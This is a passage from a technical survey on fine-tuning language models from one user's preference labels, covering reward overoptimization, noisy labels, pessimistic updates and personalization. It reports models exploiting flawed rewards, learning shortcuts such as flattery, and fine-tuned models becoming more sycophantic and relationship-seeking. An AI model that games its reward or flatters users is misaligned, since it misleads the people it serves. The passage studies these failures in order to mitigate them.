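where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. True reward peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. More training labels raised the true reward and reduced the overoptimization. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early: it kept the policy closer to the original but didn't achieve a higher true reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

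The policy can safely move further when there are more labels. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL budget should grow roughly with $\ln(1+2pM)$, where $pM$ is the number of relevant comparisons. This logarithm is 4.6 for 50 relevant comparisons and 9.2 for 5,000, so the budget only about doubles when the number of labels grows a hundredfold. Their experiments supported the predicted growth in reward but didn't test this budget rule separately.

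Zhu and colleagues ran a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 possible outputs, which is the measurement closest in size to one session. With ordinary reward fitting, true reward fell as they loosened the KL limit. However, they ran each setting only once and deliberately chose a case with very uneven coverage.

### Noisy labels and shortcuts

Some labels are wrong. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in a widely used preference dataset are noisy. At that rate, a session of 50 labels would contain about 12 wrong ones, and a model trained for long enough would learn them all.

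Im and Li analyze DPO, IPO and a related method after a limited number of training steps. Their guarantee holds as long as the share of reversed labels is at most one half minus a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of labels. This square root is 0.28 for 50 labels and 0.04 for 5,000. The margin also grows when the preferred and rejected examples are hard to tell apart. A model can therefore learn a clear, consistent request such as "no emojis" despite some mistaken clicks, but it needs many more labels to learn a subtle preference about tone.

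A correct label can also mislead a reward model if the winner differs from the loser in several ways, as the plain apology did. A model that learns "shorter is better" fits that choice perfectly, but will then favor a uselessly short answer to a medical question. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call such features shortcuts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, and their examples include length, an agreeable tone and flattery. If the chosen answers in the training data mostly agree with the user, a reward model can learn to favor agreement, and then ranks an answer that agrees above a better one that disagrees.

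With few labels, many irrelevant features can match the user's choices by chance, and a model can learn them as shortcuts. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the user's taste, and in each pair either answer is equally likely to have more of it. After five labels, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the chosen answer always had more of the feature or always had less. Among 100 independent features of this kind, about six would look like perfect predictors. After ten labels, the expected number falls to about 0.2.

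More labels don't remove a shortcut that regularly accompanies quality. If a model's more careful answers are also longer, a thousand ordinary comparisons will favor length as well as care. The developer needs pairs that separate the two, such as a careful short answer against a careless long one. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far from the best achievable, because they show which of two answers is better but not by how much.

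IPO's finite target doesn't solve the shortcut problem, since a model can reach the target by changing the wrong feature. Fisch and colleagues tested this with sets of 30,000 summary comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the labels were biased by length, DPO and IPO did significantly worse than methods that trained against explicit reward models, particularly pessimistic ones.

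## How do pessimistic updates work, and what do they guarantee?

A pessimistic update scores each possible change to a model using a low but plausible estimate of its reward. In theory, the updated model is no worse than the original and close to the best policy that the labels cover well. These guarantees concern the preferences of whoever gave the labels, and the known proofs establish little about a session of 50 labels.

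### A choice between two answers

Suppose people have compared two new answers with the reference model's answer to the same request. Answer A won 70 of 100 comparisons, and answer B won 4 of 4. B has the higher win rate, but that may be due to chance. An answer that is only as good as the reference has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four comparisons. If a developer tests 20 such answers four times each, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them wins every time.

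A pessimist compares lower confidence bounds instead:

$$p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

Here $p$ is the observed win rate and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The true win rate lies above this bound at least 95% of the time. The bound is 0.578 for A and 0.388 for B, so the pessimist picks A. If only B were available, the pessimist would keep the reference answer, because B's bound is below the 0.5 that the reference scores against itself. B would need six straight wins in total to replace the reference and nine to overtake A.

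The 95% guarantee applies to one answer at a time. To cover 100 candidate answers at once, the developer has to use $\ln 2000$ instead of $\ln 20$, and B then needs 16 straight wins to replace the reference.

A language model can write far too many answers to count wins for each. The general method therefore works with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that all fit the labels reasonably well, and chooses the policy whose worst result within that set is best:

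$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\right)$$

The formula subtracts the reference model's reward because comparisons only reveal differences in reward. After this subtraction, the reference model scores zero under every reward function in the set, so the method changes the model only if the change is an improvement under all of them. If the set contains the true reward, the new model can't be worse than the reference model.

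### Why the labels need to cover only one good policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this idea out for rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ fixed features. In a language model, the features can come from the network without its last layer. The method first fits the weights to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. It then values each policy at its fitted reward minus a penalty, which is proportional to

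$$\left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\right\|$$

- $\phi_\pi$ is the list of average feature values of the policy's outputs.
- $v$ is a baseline, such as the features most common in the data.
- $\Sigma$ records how much the two outputs in each labeled pair differed in each feature.

Suppose a user labels 50 pairs of apologies, of which 48 differ only in length and 2 only in warmth. The penalty for changing warmth is then about five times the penalty for an equal change in length ($\sqrt{48/2} \approx 4.9$). The update can make the model's apologies shorter on this evidence, but it will make them colder only if the estimated benefit is much larger.

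If the labels test every feature at least a little, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi^*} - v)\right\|$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $C$ is a fixed constant, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1/4 that shrinks as the possible rewards spread out. More labels reduce the error, more features increase it, and the last factor measures how well the labels cover $\pi^*$.

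The coverage of other policies doesn't appear in the bound. To see why, write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's true value and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its pessimistic estimate, both measured from the same baseline. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)$$

The first step holds because the estimate is never above the true value. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The remaining term is how far the method underestimates $\pi^*$, which depends only on how well people tested outputs like those of $\pi^*$. In the example with two answers, the 100 comparisons of A ensure that the chosen answer isn't much worse than A, however little anyone knows about B.

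Without pessimism, the method may choose a policy because it overestimates that policy's reward, so the labels have to cover every policy it might choose. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible outputs in which ordinary reward fitting loses at least 0.1 in average reward for any number of labels above one. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. They simulate this problem with 10 to 500 labels, repeating each size 100 times, and the results match the theory. They also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

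For one session, the bound is too loose to be useful. With 50 labels and 95% certainty, the square root is at least 36 for 4,000 features and at least 1.4 for three. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because the constant $C$ is unknown, but comparing them, a session can probably support updating a few features much better than updating a whole network.

The method also needs features that stay fixed, whereas training a neural network changes them. Developers therefore use approximations.

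### Reward ensembles

One approximation is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels, each with different random starting values for the output layer and a different order of examples. They tried two pessimistic ways to combine the scores, either taking the lowest or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

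Suppose the five models score the plain apology and the unlabeled one about the courier's problems.

| | Plain apology | Courier story |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 0.2, 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The mean favors the courier story because one model overrates it. Both pessimistic scores favor the plain apology.

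The experiments used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges, and ensembles of much smaller models. When a system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model. The gain was up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were deliberately reversed. Neither pessimistic score led to overoptimization in these tests, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy.

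With reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to do the same, and that noticeably lowered performance. Coste and colleagues used up to 46,000 prompts and found that ensembles and more data each improved the results.

The developer has to train five reward models and run all of them on every answer the policy generates. This takes extra memory and computation even when the models are LoRA adapters, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a version that needs less of both, in which one shared network has several small output layers and the lowest of their scores is used.

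### An added supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, obtain pessimism without any reward model. They start with an imaginary opponent that picks the reward function. The opponent tries to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with a baseline, but it pays a cost for contradicting the labels. Under certain conditions, finding the best policy against this opponent is equivalent to minimizing

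$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \eta\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$$

averaged over the labels. The added term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the preferred answer $y_w$, and $\eta$ sets its weight.

DPO alone can shift probability to texts that nobody compared, while the added term favors solutions in which the preferred text stays probable. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers, which the reference model writes 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The only label marks the first as better than the second. One optimal DPO policy writes the first answer half the time and the third, which is the worst, the other half. With the added term, the policy always writes the first.

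That solves the problem of untested answers, but the method still treats a single label as certain. In a short session, a developer would need early stopping or a limit on update size.

The added term takes almost no extra computation. Liu and colleagues tested it on two models with around seven billion parameters, one trained on about 60,000 prompts and the other on about 7,000 comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. Each figure comes from only 150 examples, so neither differs significantly from 50%. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the larger dataset, but only from 15.4% to 15.5% for the smaller one. The two models also differed in other ways, but these results show no sign that the method helps more when there are fewer labels.

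### The chi-squared penalty

Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires a convexity condition, which roughly means that if the model can represent two reward functions, it can also represent a blend of them. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call such a condition unrealistic for language models and show that the guarantee can fail without it. They attribute overoptimization to the KL penalty, which they prove is too weak to prevent it.

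Suppose training raises the share of one rare output to 50%. If the reference model wrote it once in 10,000 answers, the KL divergence is 3.9. If the reference model wrote it once in a million, the labels are about a hundred times less likely to include it, but the divergence only rises to 6.2. The coverage coefficient reflects the difference much better:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

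The coefficient rises from about 2,500 to about 250,000. The chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to it, so a penalty based on that divergence becomes severe where the reference model rarely produced outputs for people to judge.

Huang and colleagues add this penalty to the KL penalty by changing one line of DPO. Wherever DPO uses $\log z$, with $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, their method uses $z + \log z$. For an output that has become 100 times as probable, the new expression equals 104.6, while $\log z$ equals 4.6.

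The earlier example of a flawed reward model that slightly overrates a rare, bad output shows this effect. Before training, the bad output makes up 2% of outputs, and the average true quality is 0.743. The table shows the best policy under each penalty. The combined penalty gives its two parts equal weight.

| Weight $\beta$ | Bad output, KL only | True quality, KL only | Bad output, KL and chi-squared | True quality, KL and chi-squared |
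|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 | 3% | 0.790 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.861 | 5% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 | 7% | 0.867 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 | 10% | 0.851 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.400 | 37% | 0.714 |

The combined penalty makes a poor choice of $\beta$ much less harmful. But at a weight of 0.1 it also slows the useful shift from the mediocre output to the good one, and at 0.001 the trained model is still worse than the original.

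The guarantee limits how much worse the trained model can be than any other policy, and this limit grows with that policy's coverage coefficient. It assumes that the reference model wrote the labeled outputs. This holds when a user judges the current model's own answers, but usually not for a public dataset of other models' answers. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that for more general preferences, covering a single good policy isn't enough.

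### PEPO: keeping what separate models agree on

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption about who wrote the outputs. Its method, PEPO, splits the labels into separate subsets and trains a LoRA adapter on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. When the model answers, PEPO gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any adapter assigns it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one.

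Suppose three adapters give the plain apology, the gushing one and the courier story these probabilities:

| | Plain | Gushing | Courier story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Adapter 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Adapter 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Lowest | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| After rescaling | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The third adapter's enthusiasm for the courier story has little effect because the other two don't share it. (The full method also includes a correction for each prompt, which this example leaves out.)

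Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of answers from many different language models. They measured how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked each trained model's answer over the answer from the same model before training, using 805 prompts.

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared penalty | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
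| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. However, each figure comes from the method's best training epoch, which a developer can't identify without many extra comparisons. Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then got much worse. With enough adapters (two for the seven-billion-parameter models and three for Llama), PEPO's win rate leveled off instead.

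Training with PEPO takes no more computation than DPO, since each adapter uses only part of the data. Generating answers takes more, because every adapter must process every token. Barla and colleagues mostly applied the minimum token by token, which is an approximation. Sampling from the exact distribution means drawing whole answers and rejecting those on which the adapters disagree. For the 805 prompts, this took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.25 hours for the approximation. PEPO doesn't produce a single set of weights, so a provider that used it for a shared model would have to run several adapters to answer each user.

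The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and answers. For $|\mathcal{X}|$ prompts and $|\mathcal{A}|$ answers, it requires at least $3.5\,\ln(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2/\delta)$ adapters, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Even one prompt with three answers requires 19 adapters at 95% certainty ($\delta = 0.05$). Dividing a session's 50 labels among them would give each adapter two or three.

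The tests closest to this scale are small simulations without a language model. In one with 20 possible answers, PEPO always found the best answer and learned fastest with three subsets. In another with three answers, the reference model gave the best answer a probability of 0.025%, although it made up 93% of the data. The chi-squared method treated the best answer as untested and rejected it, while PEPO found it. No known experiment trains a language model with any of these methods on one session's labels.

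### What pessimism misses

Strict pessimism can prevent a model from learning anything. If a user labels 50 different pairs, each winning answer has won its only comparison, and the lower bound on its win rate is below zero. A method that treated every answer separately would therefore leave the model unchanged. To learn from these labels, a method has to combine them through features the answers share. If the shorter answer won in 40 of the 50 pairs, the lower bound for "shorter is better" is 0.63, which is above 0.5 and so justifies a change. The bound is still 0.52 after allowing for 100 candidate features.

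Combining labels in this way makes pessimism vulnerable to errors that the labels share. If the better answers in a session also happen to be longer, all five reward models in an ensemble may learn to reward length, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that their scores are reliable. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the lowest score protects the policy only if at least one model doesn't overestimate the reward. According to *Scalable Ensembling*, earlier research found that ensembles work better when each member has its own pretraining, which is too expensive for most developers. PEPO's separate subsets help against accidental clicks but not against a bias that all the labels share.

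If the goal is to help other people, one user's taste is this kind of shared bias. Suppose, as before, that the variance is 0.25 between people and 1 within one person's labels, and that 100 labels from one user show an average preference of 0.7 for plain apologies. The 95% lower bound on that user's own preference is 0.54, so a pessimistic method would make the change for this user. The bound for the average user is −0.14, because it also includes the uncertainty from differences between people, so the method would leave the shared model alone. Disagreement within an ensemble trained on one person's labels can't reflect this extra uncertainty.

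### Explore when collecting labels, be cautious when updating

Pessimism also makes poor use of a user who can still answer questions. A pessimistic method that always shows answer A never learns whether B is better. An optimistic method adds the margin of error to each estimate instead of subtracting it. That gives 0.82 for A and the maximum of 1 for B, so the method asks for another comparison of B.

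The theory supports both approaches, for different situations. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline learning, where the data are fixed and may cover too little, from online learning, where the learner collects its own data and has to balance exploring against using what it knows. The formulas often differ only in sign. Zhu and colleagues point out that the quantity their method penalizes is also the one to maximize when choosing which pair to label next. Huang and colleagues note that reversing the sign of the added supervised loss gives an online method that seeks out new outputs and has a guarantee without the convexity condition. Information-directed exploration, which needed less than a tenth of the usual labels in simulation, likewise looks for pairs on which its reward models disagree.

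A developer can therefore explore while collecting labels and be pessimistic when deciding what to deploy. Suppose the user compares B with the reference ten more times. If B wins nine of them, its record is 13 out of 14 and its lower bound is 0.60, so B replaces A. If B wins only five, the bound falls to 0.32 and A stays. A developer who checks after every label needs a somewhat wider margin, because each check is another chance for B to pass by luck.

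Updating the shared weights calls for more caution than choosing answers to compare because it can do more harm. A bad answer shown during a comparison wastes a few seconds of one person's time, and that person's rejection of it is useful information. After an update to the shared weights, the model may give the same bad answer to everyone.

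## How can a model learn from one user without imposing that user's taste on others?

A developer can store a user's personal taste in parameters that serve only that user, and update the shared weights only to the extent that the user's feedback probably reflects what other people want. Some methods need only 10 to 30 comparisons to fit these personal parameters. But in the largest test with real people, models tuned to individuals did only slightly better than a single model tuned on everyone's preferences.

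### Why pessimism can't detect an unusual user

A pessimistic method can treat one user's taste as a common preference, and more labels from that user reduce its uncertainty without correcting the error. For the user whose average preference for plain apologies is 0.7, the 95% lower bound on that preference rises from 0.54 after 100 labels to 0.65 after 1,000, even if most people prefer gushing apologies.

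Splitting the labels into subsets, as PEPO does, doesn't solve this. If five adapters each learn from 20 of the user's labels, the lowest of their five averages will typically be about 0.44, which still clearly favors the plain apology. With 200 labels each, the lowest average will typically be about 0.62.

Five adapters trained on five different people would disagree much more. If the variance in taste between people is 0.25, as before, and each person gives 20 labels, the lowest of the five averages will typically be 0.64 below what the average person wants. A provider with many users could therefore divide the labels by person instead of at random.

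### Counting differences between users as uncertainty

With only one user's labels, the developer has to add the missing uncertainty by hand. Before seeing any labels, suppose the developer expects the common preference $r$ to be around zero, with variance $s^2$. The average of one user's $m$ labels differs from $r$ for two reasons: the user's taste is personal, and the labels are noisy. If all three quantities follow bell curves, the best estimate of $r$ is the user's average multiplied by

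$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}$$

- $s^2$ is the variance of common preferences from one question to another.
- $\tau^2$ is the between-user variance.
- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in a single label.

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards the starting guess. The table uses $s^2 = \tau^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Labels from one user | Weight if the model ignores differences between users | Weight for the common preference | Weight for this user's own preference |
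|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.499 | 0.998 |

In the estimate of the common preference, the weight on one user's average label never exceeds 0.5, however many labels the user gives. After 100 labels with an average of 0.7, the developer should estimate the common preference at 0.34 and this user's own preference at 0.69. A model that ignores differences between users would estimate the common preference at 0.67. Ten users with ten labels each also give 100 labels, but their average would get a weight of 0.88.

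Shrinkage alone may not protect other users. Halving a reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL weight $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ can outweigh the shrinkage. Suppose the reference model writes a plain apology half the time and a different one the other half. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a common reward of 0.34 for the plain apology still makes the trained model write it 97% of the time.

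The developer can therefore apply pessimism to the shrunken estimate. After one user's 100 labels, the common preference still has a variance of $s^2(1-w)$, about 0.13, so its 95% lower bound is −0.24. (The earlier bound of −0.14 for the average user didn't include a starting guess.) If a second user's 100 labels showed the same average, the bound would rise to −0.02. A third user with the same average would raise it to 0.10, which would justify changing the shared model.

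To estimate $\tau^2$, a provider needs several labels from each of many users. Suppose each user gives ten labels on a question, and the users' averages have a variance of 0.35. If noise accounts for 0.10 of that, the remaining 0.25 is the between-user variance.

*PEBS* estimates it this way and uses the result to adjust a reward model to each person. It fits a personal formula for converting the model's rewards into that person's scores, then shrinks the formula towards the population's. For 1,394 PRISM users, who scored answers from 0 to 100, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one formula for everyone. It was 7.0% lower with separate formulas and 8.6% lower with shrunken ones. Part of this gain came from learning that some people give higher scores in general, so it remained even after the researcher scrambled the rewards. The adjustment almost never changes which of two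 answers the reward model ranks higher for a user, and mainly corrects the model's estimate of how strongly the user prefers one.

### Personal weights on shared features

The split into a common and a personal preference becomes more useful when the personal part applies to many questions at once. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each user's reward as a weighted sum of features that all users share:

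$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_j$ scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ on feature $j$, and $\lambda_{u,j}$ is how much user $u$ cares about that feature. Suppose the plain apology scores 1 higher than the gushing one on brevity and 1 lower on warmth. A user with weights of 1.0 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth prefers the plain apology by 0.5, while a second user with weights of 1.4 and 0.2 prefers it by 1.2. The second user's weights also predict what they will want in a cover letter.

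A neural network learns the features from many people's labels, without anyone naming them in advance. The developer then freezes the network, so a new user's labels can change only that user's weights. In the experiments, using more than about six features helped little, so the system has little to learn about each person. It asks each user about the answers for which that user's reward is most uncertain. With 15 questions chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones.

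Finally, the system steers the language model towards answers with a high personal reward, for example by generating several and showing the one with the highest reward. The language model's weights don't change, so other users aren't affected.

Barreto and colleagues independently arrived at the same design. Their simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the method predicted that user's choices correctly about 70% of the time, and 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons worked no better than leaving that model unchanged. The ordinary model's features came from training that treated all raters as one person, and they didn't capture how people differ.

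With very few labels, the starting point for a user's weights matters. Shenfeld and colleagues pull a new user's weights towards zero, which in effect assumes that the user has no preferences. Pulling them towards the average user's weights would follow the logic of shrinkage more closely, and a new user would then start with the common taste.

### Prefixes, examples and summaries

The personal part can also go into the model's input. In P-RLHF, the framework that Li and colleagues built around personal offsets, each user has a short prefix of learned numbers that the model processes before the prompt. The prefix combines a generic part, which serves anyone the system doesn't know, with the user's own part. Training uses each label twice:

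$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{this user's prefix}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{generic prefix})$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, as in most of the experiments, the personal and generic versions count equally. The generic term doesn't include shrinkage. A user who gives 1,000 labels influences the generic version a hundred times as much as one who gives ten, unless the provider caps each user's influence. The language model also trains together with the prefixes, so the method only partly separates users' tastes.

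Li and colleagues tested the separation with ten simulated raters of summaries. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For an unknown user, the trained model wrote summaries about as long as those from ordinary DPO, which followed the majority. For the three who preferred short summaries, it produced empty ones. Li and colleagues count this as a success because these simulated raters would have chosen the shortest possible summary. A real user who likes brevity would not choose an empty summary, so the personal part also needs protection against overoptimization.

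Few-shot preference optimization (*FSPO*; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts a few of the user's labeled comparisons into the prompt. A general-purpose model may not make good use of them, so FSPO trains it on many simulated users. Each training step gives the model some of one user's choices and trains it to favor the answer that the same user chose on a different question. The model can then infer a real user's taste from the examples in the prompt without further training. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user, then uses that description when answering.

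Preference learning using summarization (PLUS) stores only a written description of each user. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan et al., 2025) trains one model to summarize a user's past conversations and a reward model to predict the user's choices from the summary. The summarizing model earns a higher reward when its summary makes those predictions more accurate. Without this training, summaries tend to record what the user talked about, such as a late parcel, and miss the style of answer the user likes. PLUS predicted choices 11 to 77% more accurately than an ordinary reward model. Users can also read and correct a summary, which they can't do with a list of learned numbers.

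### Do people prefer the personalized answers?

The table shows how often the personalized answers won.

| Method | Users | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorization | 28 volunteers, 15 comparisons each | GPT-4o's default answers | 67% |
| P-RLHF | 20 PRISM users, played by GPT-4o | Ordinary DPO | 62–66% |
| FSPO | 1,500 simulated users | The original Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% |
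| FSPO | 50 real people | The original Llama 3.2 3B | 68% |
| PLUS | PRISM users | GPT-4o's default answers | 72% |

The two studies with volunteers tested on new questions, so they are good evidence that a few labels can improve answers to the same user's new requests. The result for the 28 volunteers is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The P-RLHF figures are slightly too high because Li and colleagues counted each tie as a win for both sides.

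Neither study with volunteers shows how much of the improvement was personal, because neither compared a user's personalized answers with answers tailored to somebody else. The personalized answers could have won because training improved them in ways that everyone likes, not because they matched the user's taste. The FSPO results for simulated users suggest that such general improvement matters. A model given ordinary IPO training won 72.4% of comparisons against the original model, and its margin above 50% was about two-thirds of FSPO's.

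Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this directly. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries, two years after those people had rated answers for PRISM. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- the original Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model trained with ordinary DPO on all the PRISM users' preferences
- a version trained with P-RLHF, using the person's own prefix
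- a Llama model whose prompt described the person, based on demographic data or on a summary of their past ratings and conversations.

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the original and to the one with a description in its prompt, even though the descriptions used 38 times as many tokens at inference. But the personal prefix improved only marginally on ordinary DPO, so most of the benefit came from preferences that people shared.

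Of these experiments, this one comes closest to learning from one session. PRISM contains about 19.5 comparisons per person on average, according to *EXACT* (2026), and as few as ten for some. That may be too few to learn a person's taste with this method, and some tastes may have changed in two years. The small difference is also consistent with the earlier finding that reward models fitted to PRISM learned almost nothing specific to individual people.

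Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants did. But they talked about different topics, and they predicted a person's judgments far less accurately than that person's own earlier judgments would have. Simulations may be good enough for comparing methods on average, but they are weak evidence that a method has captured a particular person's taste.

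### When the shared part needs to learn too

Updating only the personal part is safest for other users, but it can leave the model with too little to learn from. Cao, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) with a system called TAP-PER. Like P-RLHF, it gives each user a prefix, in this case about 32,000 numbers. It also has shared modules that select relevant items from the user's history and help the language model use them.

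Cao and colleagues tested the model on two tasks: tagging movies the way a particular user would, and writing titles in the style of a particular researcher. They first trained the system on the older half of each user's history, then supplied the newer half in five batches. They compared updating the prefix alone with updating both the prefix and the shared modules.

Researchers' histories averaged 443 records, or about 44 per batch, and updating only the prefix steadily improved their titles. Movie taggers' histories averaged 56 records, or five or six per batch, and updating only the prefix helped much less. Updating the shared modules as well brought both tasks to within about one point of retraining the whole system from scratch.

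A session of 50 labels has about as many examples as the shorter histories, but a record carries more information than a preference label because it contains the user's own tag or title. An update from one or two records could be unstable, and Cao and colleagues recommend relying on the shared modules until a user has supplied enough reliable data.

Shared learning can also help people who contributed nothing to it. In another test, Cao and colleagues trained the personalization modules on half of the users and tested them on the other half, with an empty prefix. Movie tags for these new users were 62.7% accurate, compared with 60.7% for a model that had learned only the general task. The titles improved more. However, the modules had learned from many users at once, so the result doesn't show how one user's update would affect everyone else.

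### What other users lose

Each user's data takes up little storage. At two bytes per number, a TAP-PER prefix takes about 65 kilobytes, although caching 100 of the user's past records adds 0.8 megabytes. Reward factorization needs only a few numbers per person.

The larger drawback is that other users don't benefit from corrections that apply to them too. One fault in the gushing apology that the user rejected was a discount nobody had offered. If the provider stores the rejection only in that user's parameters, the next shopkeeper will also get an invented discount and have to report it.

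We can use the shrinkage formula to decide what to share. For an invented discount, $\tau^2$ is close to zero, so ten labels from one user should get a weight of 0.71 in the common estimate. For exclamation marks, $\tau^2$ may be large, and most of the feedback should apply only to that user. Using a single value of $\tau^2$ for all feedback would share too little of the factual correction and too much of the user's taste.

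A reward model can learn this variation from many people's labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains one to predict both the average reward and how much the reward varies when people's preferences differ, using two coarse extra labels. The method also made reinforcement learning more resistant to overoptimization. But the developer still has to find out which part of an answer a user objected to, and can't tell from a click alone.

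Personal parameters can also make a model flatter its user. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning made models more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, though the traits may harm them over time. Ordinary DPO had this effect too, so storing preferences separately isn't the only cause. But no one else's labels can counteract a user's preference for agreement in a personal prefix. Singh and colleagues warn of echo chambers for the same reason and limited their tests to harmless subjects such as travel.

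One safeguard is to keep some qualities out of the personal part. Barreto and colleagues note that a developer can add hand-made features for safety and factuality to the learned ones. If the developer also gave the hand-made features the same fixed weights for everyone, a user's approval could make apologies warmer without reducing the weight given to whether the discount exists.

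## What happens when a model is trained on one user's reactions every day?

Daily training on a user's reactions can improve a small model within a week, but the improvement may not last. In a simulated online store, only models that learned from verified successes kept their gains for two months or more. The others got worse again, and a few stopped doing the job after learning from a single polite "thank you" for a failed attempt. With daily training, the updated model also produces the next day's examples, so mistakes can build on each other.

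### A shopping assistant that trains every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models each night on the work they had done that day. Most of the experiments used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters in WebShop, a simulated store. The model read a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and had up to 15 steps to search 1,000 products and buy one. It handled 30 requests a day, and a simulated user reacted to the results.

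At night, a judge chose which attempts to use as lessons. Training then updated a LoRA adapter to make the steps in those lessons more probable, using the 150 most recent steps, or about 40 to 50 lessons. A regular test on 50 requests that were never used in training scored the updated model from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations, most lasting 14 days and a few lasting a year.

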